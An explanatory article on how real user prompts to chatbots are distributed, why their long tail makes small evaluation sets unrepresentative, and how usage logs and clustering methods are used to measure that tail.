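# The long tail of real user prompts and how to build representative AI evaluation sets

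## What a prompt distribution is and why its shape matters for evaluation

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces a written response to a written request, called a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, let people send prompts to a language model. People use them for almost every subject they write about, from schoolwork and recipes to cover letters and broken code. Before releasing a model, developers test it on a collection of prompts that is tiny compared with the number it will later receive. How well the results predict the model's performance in actual use depends on which prompts the collection contains and how many.

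### The basic terms

In the simplest case, a prompt is a single message. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *How People Use ChatGPT*, where the user submits a plain-text message and the model returns a response. But a message often makes no sense on its own, as in their example "10 more", which follows an earlier request for three cultural activities to do with teenagers. So they gave their automatic classifier the ten preceding messages along with each message it had to classify. In practice, a chatbot responds to the conversation so far and any standing instructions from the developer.

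A system's *prompt distribution* is the relative frequency of each kind of prompt it receives in a given period. For example, Chatterji and colleagues found that 10.2% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans over about a year asked for tutoring or teaching, and 4.2% concerned computer programming.

The *deployment distribution* is the distribution of prompts that a released model receives in actual use, and it is specific to one product at one time. The same paper that reports 4.2% for programming on ChatGPT cites 33% for work-related conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Part of the gap arises because the Claude figure excludes conversations unrelated to work, and the paper suggests that the two products also attract different users. Either way, a test that matches the mix of prompts on one chatbot would misrepresent use of the other.

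An *evaluation set* is any set of prompts used to test a model. It could be fifty questions that a shop's staff write to check its customer-service bot, or 10,000 messages that an engineer draws at random from last month's logs. A *curated benchmark* is an evaluation set whose items somebody wrote or selected because they are hard, easy to mark or likely to bring out a particular behaviour, regardless of how often users send such prompts. One well-known example is GSM-8K, a collection of school-level maths problems with known answers. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say such benchmarks are popular partly because they are cheap and easy to repeat, but object that the questions are not open-ended and so miss the flexible back-and-forth in which people use chatbots.

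The *head* of a prompt distribution consists of the few common kinds of prompt, such as "Make this email sound more polite." The *long tail* consists of the many kinds that are each rare but together make up much of the traffic, such as a question about how to restring a particular make of window blind.

### What "heavy-tailed" means

The languages on Chatbot Arena show the pattern on a small scale. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type any prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. By January 2024 it had collected around 240,000 votes on conversations in more than 100 languages. English accounted for 77% of the conversations and Chinese for 5%, while every other language stayed below 2%. Leaving out any one of those other languages would barely change an evaluation set, but leaving out all of them would discard about 18% of the conversations.

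In plain words, a distribution is heavy-tailed when frequency falls so slowly, going down the list from the commonest kind to the rarest, that the bottom of the list still matters to the total. People use the term for two claims of different strength. The loose claim is only that many rare kinds together hold much of the traffic. The strict claim gives the curve a definite form: the share of the kind at rank *r* is *C*/*r*^*s*, where *C* and *s* are constants. This is Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who described the pattern in word frequencies. With *s* = 1, the second kind is half as common as the top one and the tenth is a tenth as common. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie on a straight line. (Probability theory has a broader technical definition, under which a tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Power laws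 meet it, and so do some curves that are not power laws.)

Either claim can hold without the other, as four invented distributions show:

| Invented distribution | Share of the 10 commonest kinds | Share of the next 90 | Share of all the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipf's law with *s* = 1, 10,000 kinds | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| Zipf's law with *s* = 2, 10,000 kinds | 94% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 10 kinds at 5% each, 5,000 kinds at 0.01% each | 50% | 0.9% | 49% |
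| Each kind 10% rarer than the one before | 65% | 35% | 0.003% |

The steep power law obeys Zipf's law but has almost no tail worth testing. The distribution with two flat steps follows no power law, yet half of its traffic lies in kinds of prompts that each turn up once in 10,000 prompts. The loose claim, that much of the traffic lies in rare kinds, is enough for planning what a test should cover. To calculate from a sample how much traffic lies in kinds it missed, a tester needs something like the strict claim, that frequencies follow a power law.

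A claim about either sort of long tail means little unless the reader knows how finely the analyst sorted the prompts. In the ChatGPT data of Chatterji and colleagues, three topics (Practical Guidance, Seeking Information and Writing) held about 77% of conversations, and according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) the same three still lead. But these topics are very broad. Practical Guidance alone includes tutoring, creative ideas, health and fitness, and how-to advice on any subject, so even the question about the window blind falls under one of the most common topics. The classifier behind the figures had 24 categories, which its designers merged into seven topics; a newer one, in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), has 53. A few dozen categories cannot show whether frequency follows a power of rank across thousands of finer kinds. If every differently worded prompt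 counted as its own kind, however, nearly every kind would be rare.

A small share of messages can also be a large number of them. Data analysis made up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages, and so did games and role play. At June 2025 volume, that was roughly 10 million messages a day for each category.

### Three questions for an evaluation set

People who test models want to know at least three things, and a long tail makes it hard to learn them all from one set of prompts.

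A firm choosing a chatbot for its staff would want to know how good the model is on average in use. This average should weight each kind of prompt by its share of the firm's traffic. A random sample from the deployment distribution does this automatically, and it need not be large. With 1,000 prompts, and each response marked acceptable or not, the standard error (the typical distance between the sample's average and the true one) is at most 1.6 percentage points. The long tail does little harm to this estimate because rare kinds of prompt, as a group, will make up about the right share of the sample, even though most individual kinds will be missing.

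A random sample of prompts is a poor way to measure how a model does on one uncommon kind of request. Suppose an accountant cares only about data analysis, which makes up 0.4% of traffic. A random draw of 1,000 prompts would contain about four such requests, too few to judge by. If the model failed on every data-analysis prompt, its overall average would drop by only 0.4 points, which is well within the sampling error. To collect 400 of these requests at random, a tester would have to draw 100,000 prompts. Rarer kinds are even harder to measure. In the invented distribution with 5,000 kinds at 0.01% each, a draw of 1,000 prompts would include about 475 of those kinds, mostly once, and miss more than 4,500. A tester can instead sample the kind of interest separately and heavily, but the resulting set over-represents that kind, so its plain average no longer describes ordinary use.

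To learn how often a model fails badly, testers estimate a failure rate, which is the share of responses that show a defined unwanted behaviour, such as working instructions for a poison. A random sample of prompts is usually too small to contain a single case, so testers search for failures using benchmarks of harmful requests and red-teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke the behaviour. These methods find failures efficiently, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that an input that elicits a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that an estimate that is too low can miss a real failure mode, while one that is too high can raise false alarms and misdirect auditors.

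The three purposes therefore require different designs. Proportional sampling suits estimates of the average but includes few prompts from the tail. Oversampling a topic, or hunting for failures, repairs one weakness but distorts the proportions. A single set can serve more than one purpose if it is very large, or if its builders record how much they oversampled each part and correct for it afterwards, but many sets in common use have no such record because nobody drew them from traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, argues that most safety evaluations before release give limited evidence about how often unwanted behaviour will occur in use. It says that coverage is generally insufficient, the prompts are unrepresentative, and the tests are recognizable as tests. The researchers work at OpenAI and are proposing an alternative,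 so they have some interest in this conclusion, but the sampling arithmetic also supports it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the new method as a complement to targeted evaluations and red-teaming.

### Why scale matters

OpenAI disclosed in mid-2025 that ChatGPT was handling more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, up from 1 billion in December 2024, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count*. Chatterji and colleagues report an average of 2.627 billion messages a day for a week in late June 2025, on consumer plans alone. By August 2025, OpenAI's own figure for all versions of ChatGPT had passed 3 billion a day, according to a CNBC report that appears in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*. A year later OpenAI reported more than 1 billion users, so daily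 volume is probably even higher now, and 2.5 billion is a cautious round number.

At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure that occurs once in a million messages happens 2,500 times a day. A test of 1,000 prompts drawn from the same traffic has a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1000, or about 0.1%, of catching it at least once. A developer who ran a thousand such tests, each on fresh prompts, could expect to see the failure once. A test with a 95% chance of catching it would need about three million prompts, by a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three.

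| True failure rate | Failures a day at 2.5 billion messages | Chance that 1,000 test prompts show at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,500,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 250,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 25,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,500 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2.5 | 0.0001% |

The last column assumes a random draw from the deployment distribution with one response per prompt, which is generous for most tests. Even so, a model that passes all 1,000 prompts could still fail tens of thousands of times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts ordinary evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day in deployment. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from the volume of use that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent after release.

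How much this matters depends on the failure. Two and a half thousand clumsy translations a day are a nuisance, but that many wrong drug doses would be a scandal. The denominator also matters. One failure in a million messages is a very different rate from one in a million attempts to obtain a poison recipe, because such attempts are only a small part of the traffic.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

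A failure can be rare because users seldom send the prompt that triggers it (a *rare input*) or because the model seldom gives the bad response to an ordinary prompt (a *rare output*). Rare outputs are possible because a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and, in normal use, draws from them, so the same prompt can get a harmless response a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. A prompt's *elicitation probability*, a term from Jones and colleagues, is the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour.

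The overall failure rate is the sum, over all possible prompts, of each prompt's share of the traffic times its elicitation probability. A rate of one in a million can come from a single prompt that makes up a millionth of the traffic and fails every time, or from a model that fails on every prompt with probability one in a million. Most real cases presumably lie between, with uncommon prompts that fail some of the time. In each case, there are 2,500 failures a day.

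Jones and colleagues define two measures, only the first of which depends on whether failures are concentrated in a few queries or spread across many. Their *behavior frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, so it counts only prompts that fail routinely. Their *aggregate risk* is the probability that at least one bad response appears when each of *n* queries gets one response. If each of 10,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the behavior frequency is zero at a threshold of one half, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If instead one query in 10,000 fails every time and the others never do, the behavior frequency is 0.01%, and a random draw of 10,000 queries again has an aggregate risk of 63%.

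In their experiments, many queries had small but nonzero elicitation probabilities, often below 0.01. This was true even of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that seemed ineffective after one try. For their misuse tests, though, they had a language model write queries meant to elicit instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. The result shows that rare outputs exist, but not how the failures in everyday traffic divide between the two sources.

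Testers need different methods for finding rare outputs and rare inputs. Sampling the same prompt enough times will reveal a rare output, and statistical methods can reduce the number of samples needed. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do this in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* by repeatedly shifting their sampling effort towards partial texts that seem more likely to end in the rare event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* also estimates a probability for a fixed input. Neither technique helps when a rare input is missing from the evaluation set, because the tester then needs more prompts or better-chosen ones.

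Failures on rare prompts are also more sensitive to distribution shift, a difference between the prompts a test was drawn from and the prompts users send later. Suppose an odd prompt that always triggers a failure spreads on a forum and rises from one message in a million to one in 10,000. At ChatGPT's volume, daily failures from that prompt would go from 2,500 to 250,000 with no change in the model. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance on every prompt would stay at 2,500 a day.

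## Where logged prompts come from and whom they represent

A tester needs a product's own logs to draw a random sample of its users' prompts, but companies seldom share them. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to competition, and notes that most organisations cannot afford to run their own chatbot to collect conversations. Outsiders mostly rely on two substitutes. A few research groups have published the text of conversations they collected. OpenAI and Anthropic publish percentages that software computes from their private logs, but not the prompts themselves.

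All these sources leave out some people and some requests, which biases the log when the omissions are related to what people ask, as they usually are. If a kind of prompt makes up a share *p* of all traffic and each such prompt has a probability *q* of reaching the log, its share of the log is *p* × *q* divided by the average *q* across all traffic. For example, if questions about personal debt are 5% of traffic but half as likely as other prompts to reach the log, they will make up about 2.6% of it. With a million conversations, the standard error of that figure is below 0.02 percentage points, but the figure is still 2.4 points too low. A tester who knew every *q* could correct the mix by weighting, but the public logs don't include these probabilities, and weighting can't restore a kind of prompt whose *q* is zero.

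### Visitors who came to compare models

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations that a team centred on the University of California, Berkeley, recorded on its website between April and August 2023. The site let anyone use 25 language models for free and without registering. Visitors could talk to one model, pick two to compare, or use Chatbot Arena. They came from about 210,000 IP addresses. To use the site, they had to accept terms that allowed the team to publish what they wrote.

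The team tried to remove conversations containing personal information but kept unsafe ones so that other researchers could study them. OpenAI's moderation software flagged about 5% of the conversations. Zheng and colleagues expect the true share to be higher because they found many harmful conversations that the software had missed.

The site attracted people who were curious about models, and the team kept them coming back by publishing rankings. Chiang and colleagues report that votes on Chatbot Arena jumped whenever they added a model or updated the ranking. Somebody trying out a new model is likely to type different things from somebody who needs to write a letter to their landlord. The 2023 data contains signs of this. Most of the English prompts that Zheng and colleagues analysed concerned coding and software. Some groups of prompts followed a single template, and scripts may have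 submitted them in bulk. The dataset may also include questions from the published benchmarks MMLU and MT-Bench, presumably because visitors pasted them in. Zheng and colleagues caution that their topic mix might not match real use.

Even within this one website, the mix of prompts varied by model. Among conversations with Vicuna-13B, which made up almost half of the total, about 3% contained a user message that the moderation software flagged. For the larger Vicuna-33B, the figure was 23%. Subsets sampled without regard to the model could therefore differ widely in their share of harmful requests.

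For the later Chatbot Arena data, which runs to January 2024, Chiang and colleagues also removed conversations that mentioned a model or its maker, such as "GPT" or "Anthropic", because a name could reveal which model was answering. The filter probably also removed innocent requests, such as a programmer's question about code that calls OpenAI's service. Chiang and colleagues describe the site's prompts as an accurate reflection of real-world applications, a stronger claim than the one in the LMSYS-Chat-1M paper. Their analysis supports only a weaker claim, that the prompts are varied and hard enough to tell models apart, and a varied set can still have the wrong proportions. English accounted for 77% of Arena conversations, whereas OpenAI reported in June 2026 that more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in another language. The two figures measure different things more than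 two years apart, but those differences are unlikely to fully explain such a wide gap.

### Volunteers and paid participants

WildChat, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues published in 2024, contains about a million conversations with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models but was not OpenAI's own product. According to Chatterji and colleagues, the chatbot's users explicitly agreed to the public release of their conversations for research. Because of this consent, the dataset raises fewer ethical concerns than most chat logs, but asking for it probably also discouraged people from typing anything they would not want strangers to read. The dataset includes little information about who the users were, so it is hard to reweight to match a known population.

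Most of these conversations are very short. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of two turns in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, counting each user or model message as a turn. More than 60% of the conversations in each dataset consist of one prompt and one answer.

Their own dataset has a median of eight turns per conversation. They recruited and paid 1,058 people through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Each participant did two tasks of their own choosing, with up to ten minutes for each, using one of 20 models without knowing which. During the conversation, participants also wrote notes, which the model could not see, on why they sent each message and what they thought of each answer. The dataset has 2,155 conversations, which is small compared with the other two, but it has far more detail about each user.

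Jin and colleagues think the longer conversations are closer to current practice, in which people increasingly work with a model over many turns. They may be right, but their study design would have lengthened conversations in any case. Participants had a time slot to fill and knew researchers would judge the quality of their notes, and the platform rejected people who finished unusually fast. Participants also used much newer models than those in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

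The instructions may also have affected the topics. The screen asked participants to think of a daily task, and the tutorial's worked example was planning a trip. A classifier tagged each conversation with every topic that applied, from a list of 36 subtopics in seven categories. Culture and lifestyle was the largest category. The largest subtopics were business and finance (9.3%), travel (9.0%), lifestyle (8.9%) and food (8.4%), while politics (0.3%) and fan fiction (0.1%) were much smaller. Jin and colleagues argue that recruitment distorted the data only slightly, since the participants resembled frequent AI users in age, education and habits. But typical users may still send an untypical mix of prompts when given suggestions. ThoughtTrace is therefore better evidence of why people write their prompts than of how often they make each kind of request.

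### ChatGPT's own users

Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, drew about 1.1 million conversations at random from ChatGPT's logs for 15 May 2024 to 26 June 2025, and picked one message from each. A language model first removed personal information. Another, GPT-5 mini, then sorted the messages by topic, by purpose and by whether they related to paid work, reading at most the first 5,000 characters of each. No researcher saw any of the messages. To check the classifiers' labels, the team compared them with human judgements on conversations from WildChat. Those conversations come from another chatbot's users, so the check is only indirect evidence of how well the labels work on ChatGPT messages.

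The sample covers the Free, Plus and Pro plans and leaves out business, enterprise and education accounts. It also leaves out:

- users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages
- users who gave their age as under 18
- people who were not logged in, a minority of users
- conversations that users had deleted
- accounts that OpenAI had banned or that were no longer active.

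The age limit almost certainly removes a lot of school homework. People presumably opt out or delete conversations more often when the subject is private. Excluding banned accounts probably removes some of the worst misuse, so an evaluation set drawn from the remaining messages would understate how often people ask for harmful things.

The three leading topics kept a combined share of nearly 80% throughout the year, but individual topics moved a good deal:

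| Topic | Share in July 2024 | Share a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking Information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical Help | 12% | about 5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | just over 7% |

Writing's share fell by a third, but Writing remained the largest topic at work, with about 40% of work-related messages. About two-thirds of all Writing messages asked ChatGPT to change, translate or comment on text the user supplied. A test made up only of requests to write from scratch would miss most of this use.

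The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Daily work messages more than tripled over that year, from 213 million to 716 million, but other messages grew eightfold. Most of the shift came from existing users changing their habits, and new users accounted for a smaller part. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that the share of Technical Help messages fell because programmers had moved to coding tools outside ChatGPT. If so, the decline is weak evidence of how much programming people do with AI.

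### Why the company figures differ

OpenAI now updates its usage statistics regularly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 and covers accounts that individuals manage, including those on the newer Go plan. The figures are not quite comparable with those in the 2025 paper because, according to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the newer series samples messages directly, whereas the paper sampled conversations and took one message from each.

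The difference matters when some kinds of conversation run longer than others. Suppose 90 conversations each contain one recipe request and ten each contain ten messages about a program. Sampling one message per conversation would put programming at 10%, while sampling messages directly would put it at 53%. OpenAI put multimedia at 7.8% of messages in August 2026, compared with just over 7% in the paper a year earlier. The change in sampling alone could explain a gap that small, although OpenAI also reports steady growth during 2026 within the newer series.

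The newer series has limits for studying the tail. OpenAI describes sampling 100,000 messages a month, applying small weights to match each day's true volume, and adding random noise to the published figures to protect privacy. In a country that sends 2% of all messages, a topic with 0.4% of the country's traffic would supply about eight sampled messages a month.

In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that 42% of Claude conversations were personal and 12% were coursework. The comparable figure for ChatGPT is 73%, but OpenAI's classifier labels only whether a message relates to work or employment, so coursework presumably counts as non-work. Adding Claude's two categories gives 54%, which narrows the gap between the products from 31 points to 19. Differences in users, dates and units of counting must account for the rest.

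The measured share of coding depends on the choice of labels, even within one company. The Decoder reported from the same Anthropic study that coding was the top use of Claude, at 35% in February 2026. In June, Anthropic (2026) introduced a classifier that labels what each conversation produced, and code and other technical work made up only about a sixth. Explanations led with 17%, followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). If a user asks why a program crashes and gets a paragraph in reply, the task is coding but the output is an explanation. Part of the drop may also be real, because coding was moving from the Claude website to Claude Code, Anthropic's separate programming tool.

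| Study | What it counted | Coding | Outside work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | One message per ChatGPT conversation, 2024–25 | 4.2%, by type of request | 73% in June 2025 |
| Anthropic, March report | Claude conversations, February 2026 | 35%, by task | 54%, of which 12% coursework |
| Anthropic, June report | Conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork, a tool for longer tasks, spring 2026 | About 17%, by output | 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, personal use only |

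Even the lower, output-based figure for coding on Claude is about four times ChatGPT's, so differences in labeling alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

The dates of a sample also matter, because a week of logs can make a seasonal request look rare or miss it. Anthropic's earlier reports each used seven days of conversations, while its newer system samples continuously. The continuous samples showed that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Recipe requests at 6 p.m. were at 2.3 times their average rate. In the March report, coursework had fallen from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on winter break, according to Anthropic. PPC Land reports that the drop was 12 percentage points where students were on holiday and 5 where they were not.

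### Traffic missing from the public logs

A random sample of all AI use would need a list of every conversation on every system, with a known chance of selection for each. No company or researcher holds such a list. Even all the public datasets combined would contain very few conversations from several large areas of use.

Business use is the most obvious gap. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that its figures understate work and education because they exclude the products for companies and schools. They also exclude the application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends prompts to a model. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or the API, and customers have reasons to keep such data confidential. Anthropic studies API traffic, but only what customers send to it directly, and it publishes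 summaries rather than prompts. It reported in September 2025 that API customers used Claude more for coding and office administration than people on the website did. A customer-service bot or a program that sorts insurance claims might send huge numbers of prompts that resemble nothing in WildChat.

Logged prompts can also lack the attachments they refer to. LMSYS-Chat-1M consists of text, and participants in ThoughtTrace typed into a text box. If someone uploads a lease and asks "Is clause 9 normal?", the question is useless as a test item without the lease. Requests to create, analyse or find images and other media make up 7.8% of ChatGPT messages, and that category does not include every question about an uploaded document.

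Other conversations are missing because users chose to keep them private. ChatGPT, for example, has a temporary mode, and OpenAI promises not to train on conversations held in it. People who use this mode, opt out of training or delete their history probably ask about health, money, sex or the law more often than others do. Bad answers on these subjects can do serious damage, so the missing conversations affect estimates of harm more than they affect average quality scores.

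The fastest-growing omission from chat logs is work by agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to The Next Web, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had about five times as many active users by mid-2026 as at the start of the year, and requests for very long jobs, with an estimated length of at least eight hours, rose almost tenfold. About a fifth of its five million weekly users were not developers. Anthropic concedes in its June report that chat transcripts no longer fully show how people use AI.

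Agent sessions also make it unclear what a sampler should count. Producing a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. If a tester sampled user messages at random, the chat or Cowork conversation would get 13 times the weight for the same result. Sampling calls to the model would instead give Claude Code too much weight, because it splits a coding job into many small calls, and Anthropic's classifier labels each as a separate task.

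## How the long tail is measured

A classifier with a fixed list of categories, like the one behind the ChatGPT figures, can count only the kinds of request its designers listed. The tail consists largely of kinds that nobody would think to list. Researchers who study it therefore often use clustering, which needs no list. An algorithm groups prompts with similar meanings, and each group, or *cluster*, represents a topic. However, the number and sizes of the clusters depend heavily on settings the researchers choose.

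### From prompts to clusters

For Chatbot Arena, Chiang and colleagues clustered visitors' prompts in four steps. They first used an OpenAI model to turn each prompt into a vector, a list of 1,536 numbers. Prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers even if they share few words, so "fix my CV" and "improve this résumé" should end up close together. Distances between vectors become less informative as the lists get longer, so the team then used UMAP to compress each list to five numbers while keeping neighbouring prompts near one another.

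The second step was clustering, with an algorithm called HDBSCAN that looks for regions where many vectors crowd together. It sets the distance between two prompts *a* and *b* to the largest of three numbers:

max{*d*(*a*, *b*), core(*a*), core(*b*)}

Here *d*(*a*, *b*) is the ordinary distance between the two vectors, and core(*a*) is the distance from *a* to its *k*th nearest neighbour, where the researcher picks *k*. A prompt with few close neighbours therefore ends up far from every other prompt. HDBSCAN links the prompts into a tree, then splits the tree into branches as it raises the required density. The researcher also sets a minimum cluster size, which was 32 for the Arena data. *Discovering key topics from short, real-world medical inquiries via natural language processing* (2020) explains that a split counts only if both parts have at least that many members. HDBSCAN keeps the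 clusters that persist over a wide range of densities and leaves the remaining prompts unassigned, as outliers.

In the third step, the team gave GPT-4 Turbo ten prompts from each cluster and had it write a label for the cluster. Finally, the team divided the number of prompts in each cluster by the total. If the analysis included all 240,000 or so conversations, the largest cluster held about 2,400 prompts, so its label is based on fewer than one in 200 of them.

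The main alternative to HDBSCAN is k-means, which requires the researcher to choose the number of clusters in advance. The algorithm places that many centres among the vectors, assigns every prompt to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. K-means doesn't label any prompt as an outlier, so an unusual prompt still goes into the closest cluster.

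### The Chatbot Arena result

The pipeline found 600 clusters, on subjects including poetry, coding, maths and medicine. The largest held about 1% of the prompts, and the sizes quickly fell below 0.5%. Poetry writing had 1.1%, wordplay and language analysis 0.7%, travel itineraries 0.4%, and film recommendations 0.2%. Since no cluster held more than about 1.1%, an evaluation set that covered only the ten largest would miss at least 89% of the prompts.

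Small clusters can differ a lot in how well they separate two models. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several clusters, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4's win rate was 96.7% on Python game programming and 53.3% on film recommendations, two clusters of about the same size. Thirty prompts give only a rough figure for each cluster, but a 43-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The measured lead of one model over another therefore depends on which of the hundreds of small clusters the test includes.

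Chiang and colleagues do not report how many prompts HDBSCAN left unclustered, and the number could be large. The nearest comparison is Gulati's 2024 blog post, *Leveraging BERTopic to Understand AI Assistant Usage Patterns*, which analysed 33,000 Arena conversations from April to June 2023. BERTopic is an open-source package that normally combines UMAP and HDBSCAN, and it left close to a third of the questions as outliers. The first topic in Gulati's list, on historical figures, had 278 questions, or about 0.8% of the conversations, which is similar to the top topic's share in the later Arena list. Other kinds of text give similar or higher outlier shares. In the medical study, HDBSCAN left out 30–60% of enquiries. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) analysed a social network whose members are all AI agents, and there HDBSCAN left out 39.7% of comments and 49.9% of posts. A reasonable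 but rough guess for the Arena prompts would be a third to a half.

The outliers are not the same as the long tail. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey that clustered research papers on the limitations of language models, found that many outliers were close in meaning to existing clusters and moved them into those clusters. The study of AI agents assigned every outlier to its nearest topic, which reduced the unclustered share from 39.7% to zero even though the comments stayed the same. Among prompts, the outliers presumably include rare requests, common requests in unusual wording, and requests that fall between two topics. Someone would have to read a sample to find the proportions.

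### Twenty topics or thousands

Zheng and colleagues used k-means on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the dataset from the same website. They took the user messages from 100,000 random English conversations, dropped those shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536, and grouped the rest into 20 clusters. GPT-4 labelled each cluster from the 100 prompts nearest its centre. Five clusters concerned coding and software, and three contained unsafe requests. When all the prompts are split into 20 clusters, the largest must hold at least 5% of them, so this method could not have produced a largest topic of 1%, whatever visitors had typed.

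Bhandarkar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions Using BERTopic*, used HDBSCAN to cluster whole conversations, including the models' answers. They set the minimum cluster size high to get about 30 broad topics, and got 29. The ten largest held 78.3% of the clustered conversations, while about 24,000 other conversations were left out as outliers. The paper names LMSYS-Chat-1M as its source but probably used a different Arena dataset, because it analyses users' votes, which LMSYS-Chat-1M lacks, and models released after that dataset's collection ended. The researchers conclude that a few dominant themes account for most use and that developers should give them priority. A lower minimum cluster size would probably have split those themes, so the result is weak support for neglecting the other topics.

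Some pipelines produce coarse and fine topics together. *Arena Explorer* (Tang, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2025) arranges Arena prompts in a hierarchy. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for studying conversations with Claude without staff having to read them. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then clusters the summaries with k-means, has a model describe each cluster, and groups thousands of small clusters under a few dozen broad headings. In a million conversations with Claude, the largest heading was web and mobile app development, with more than 10% of the total. One of the small clusters contained requests for the model to act as Dungeon Master in a role-playing game.

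| Study | Text | Clusters | Largest shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Arena prompts | 600 | Largest about 1% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 100,000 English LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations | 20, fixed in advance | Largest at least 5% |
| Bhandarkar and colleagues | English Arena conversations, including answers | 29, with a target of 30 | Ten largest 78.3% of those clustered |
| Tamkin and colleagues | A million conversations with Claude | Thousands, under a few dozen headings | Top heading over 10% |

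The data may not clearly favour one number of clusters. The study of AI agents tried every number from 5 to 50 when it merged its 3,142 comment topics into larger groups. It scored each number with the silhouette, which compares how close an item is to its own group with how close it is to the next nearest one. The score runs from −1 to 1, and values near zero mean that the groups overlap. The best score was only 0.16, for 48 groups. These comments had no sharply separated set of broad topics, and the same may well be true of user prompts.

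Topic is also only one way to divide prompts. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 24,000 conversations with models that can search the web and sorted them by what the user wanted. Factual lookups made up 19.3%. Clustering by topic would scatter those lookups among sport, medicine, finance and other subjects, which could hide the pattern if a model fails mainly on lookups.

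Two products' distributions are therefore comparable only if the same pipeline, with the same settings, produced both. The medical study found that even with the same minimum cluster size and about the same number of enquiries, more varied data gave more clusters. That is useful if the researcher wants to measure variety. But if the datasets differ in size, the same minimum is a larger share of the smaller one.

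### What the clusters hide

With a minimum cluster size of 32 in a set of 240,000 prompts, any kind of prompt rarer than one in 7,500 cannot form a cluster, so its prompts become outliers or join a neighbouring cluster. At ChatGPT's volume, a kind of request with that frequency would come up about 330,000 times a day. Lowering the minimum would reveal more kinds but also produce more accidental clusters, such as a handful of prompts that happen to share a phrase.

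Clio also loses small clusters, but it removes them to protect privacy. A cluster with very few members might identify a person or a small company, so Clio discards clusters that fall below a minimum number of conversations or separate accounts. A request from only one account will therefore not appear in the results, however often that account repeats it. As a final check, a model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that these steps limit the detail they can extract.

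When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it leaves out the size thresholds and lets authorised staff trace clusters back to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues still say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it detects only patterns across many conversations. They also warn that k-means can group rare topics badly. A lone request for help with a nerve agent might end up in a large cluster about chemistry homework, whose label would not mention it.

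In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with a known mix of topics, Clio put 94% of them under the right broad category, against 5% for random guessing, which implies about 20 categories. The test is good evidence for the accuracy of Clio's broad categories but little evidence for its counts of thousands of small clusters. A known problem at that level is that several clusters can describe the same activity. These duplicates make the list of topics look longer and individual topics look rarer than they really are.

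### Two summary measures

A count of topics gives a kind that appeared once the same importance as one that appeared a thousand times. The *effective number of topics* weights each kind by its share. If kind *i* has share *p*ᵢ, the entropy of the distribution is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

and the effective number is *e* raised to the power *H*. If all the kinds are equally common, the effective number equals the actual number. If a few kinds dominate, it is much lower. An effective number of 50 means that the traffic is as varied as if it were spread evenly over 50 kinds.

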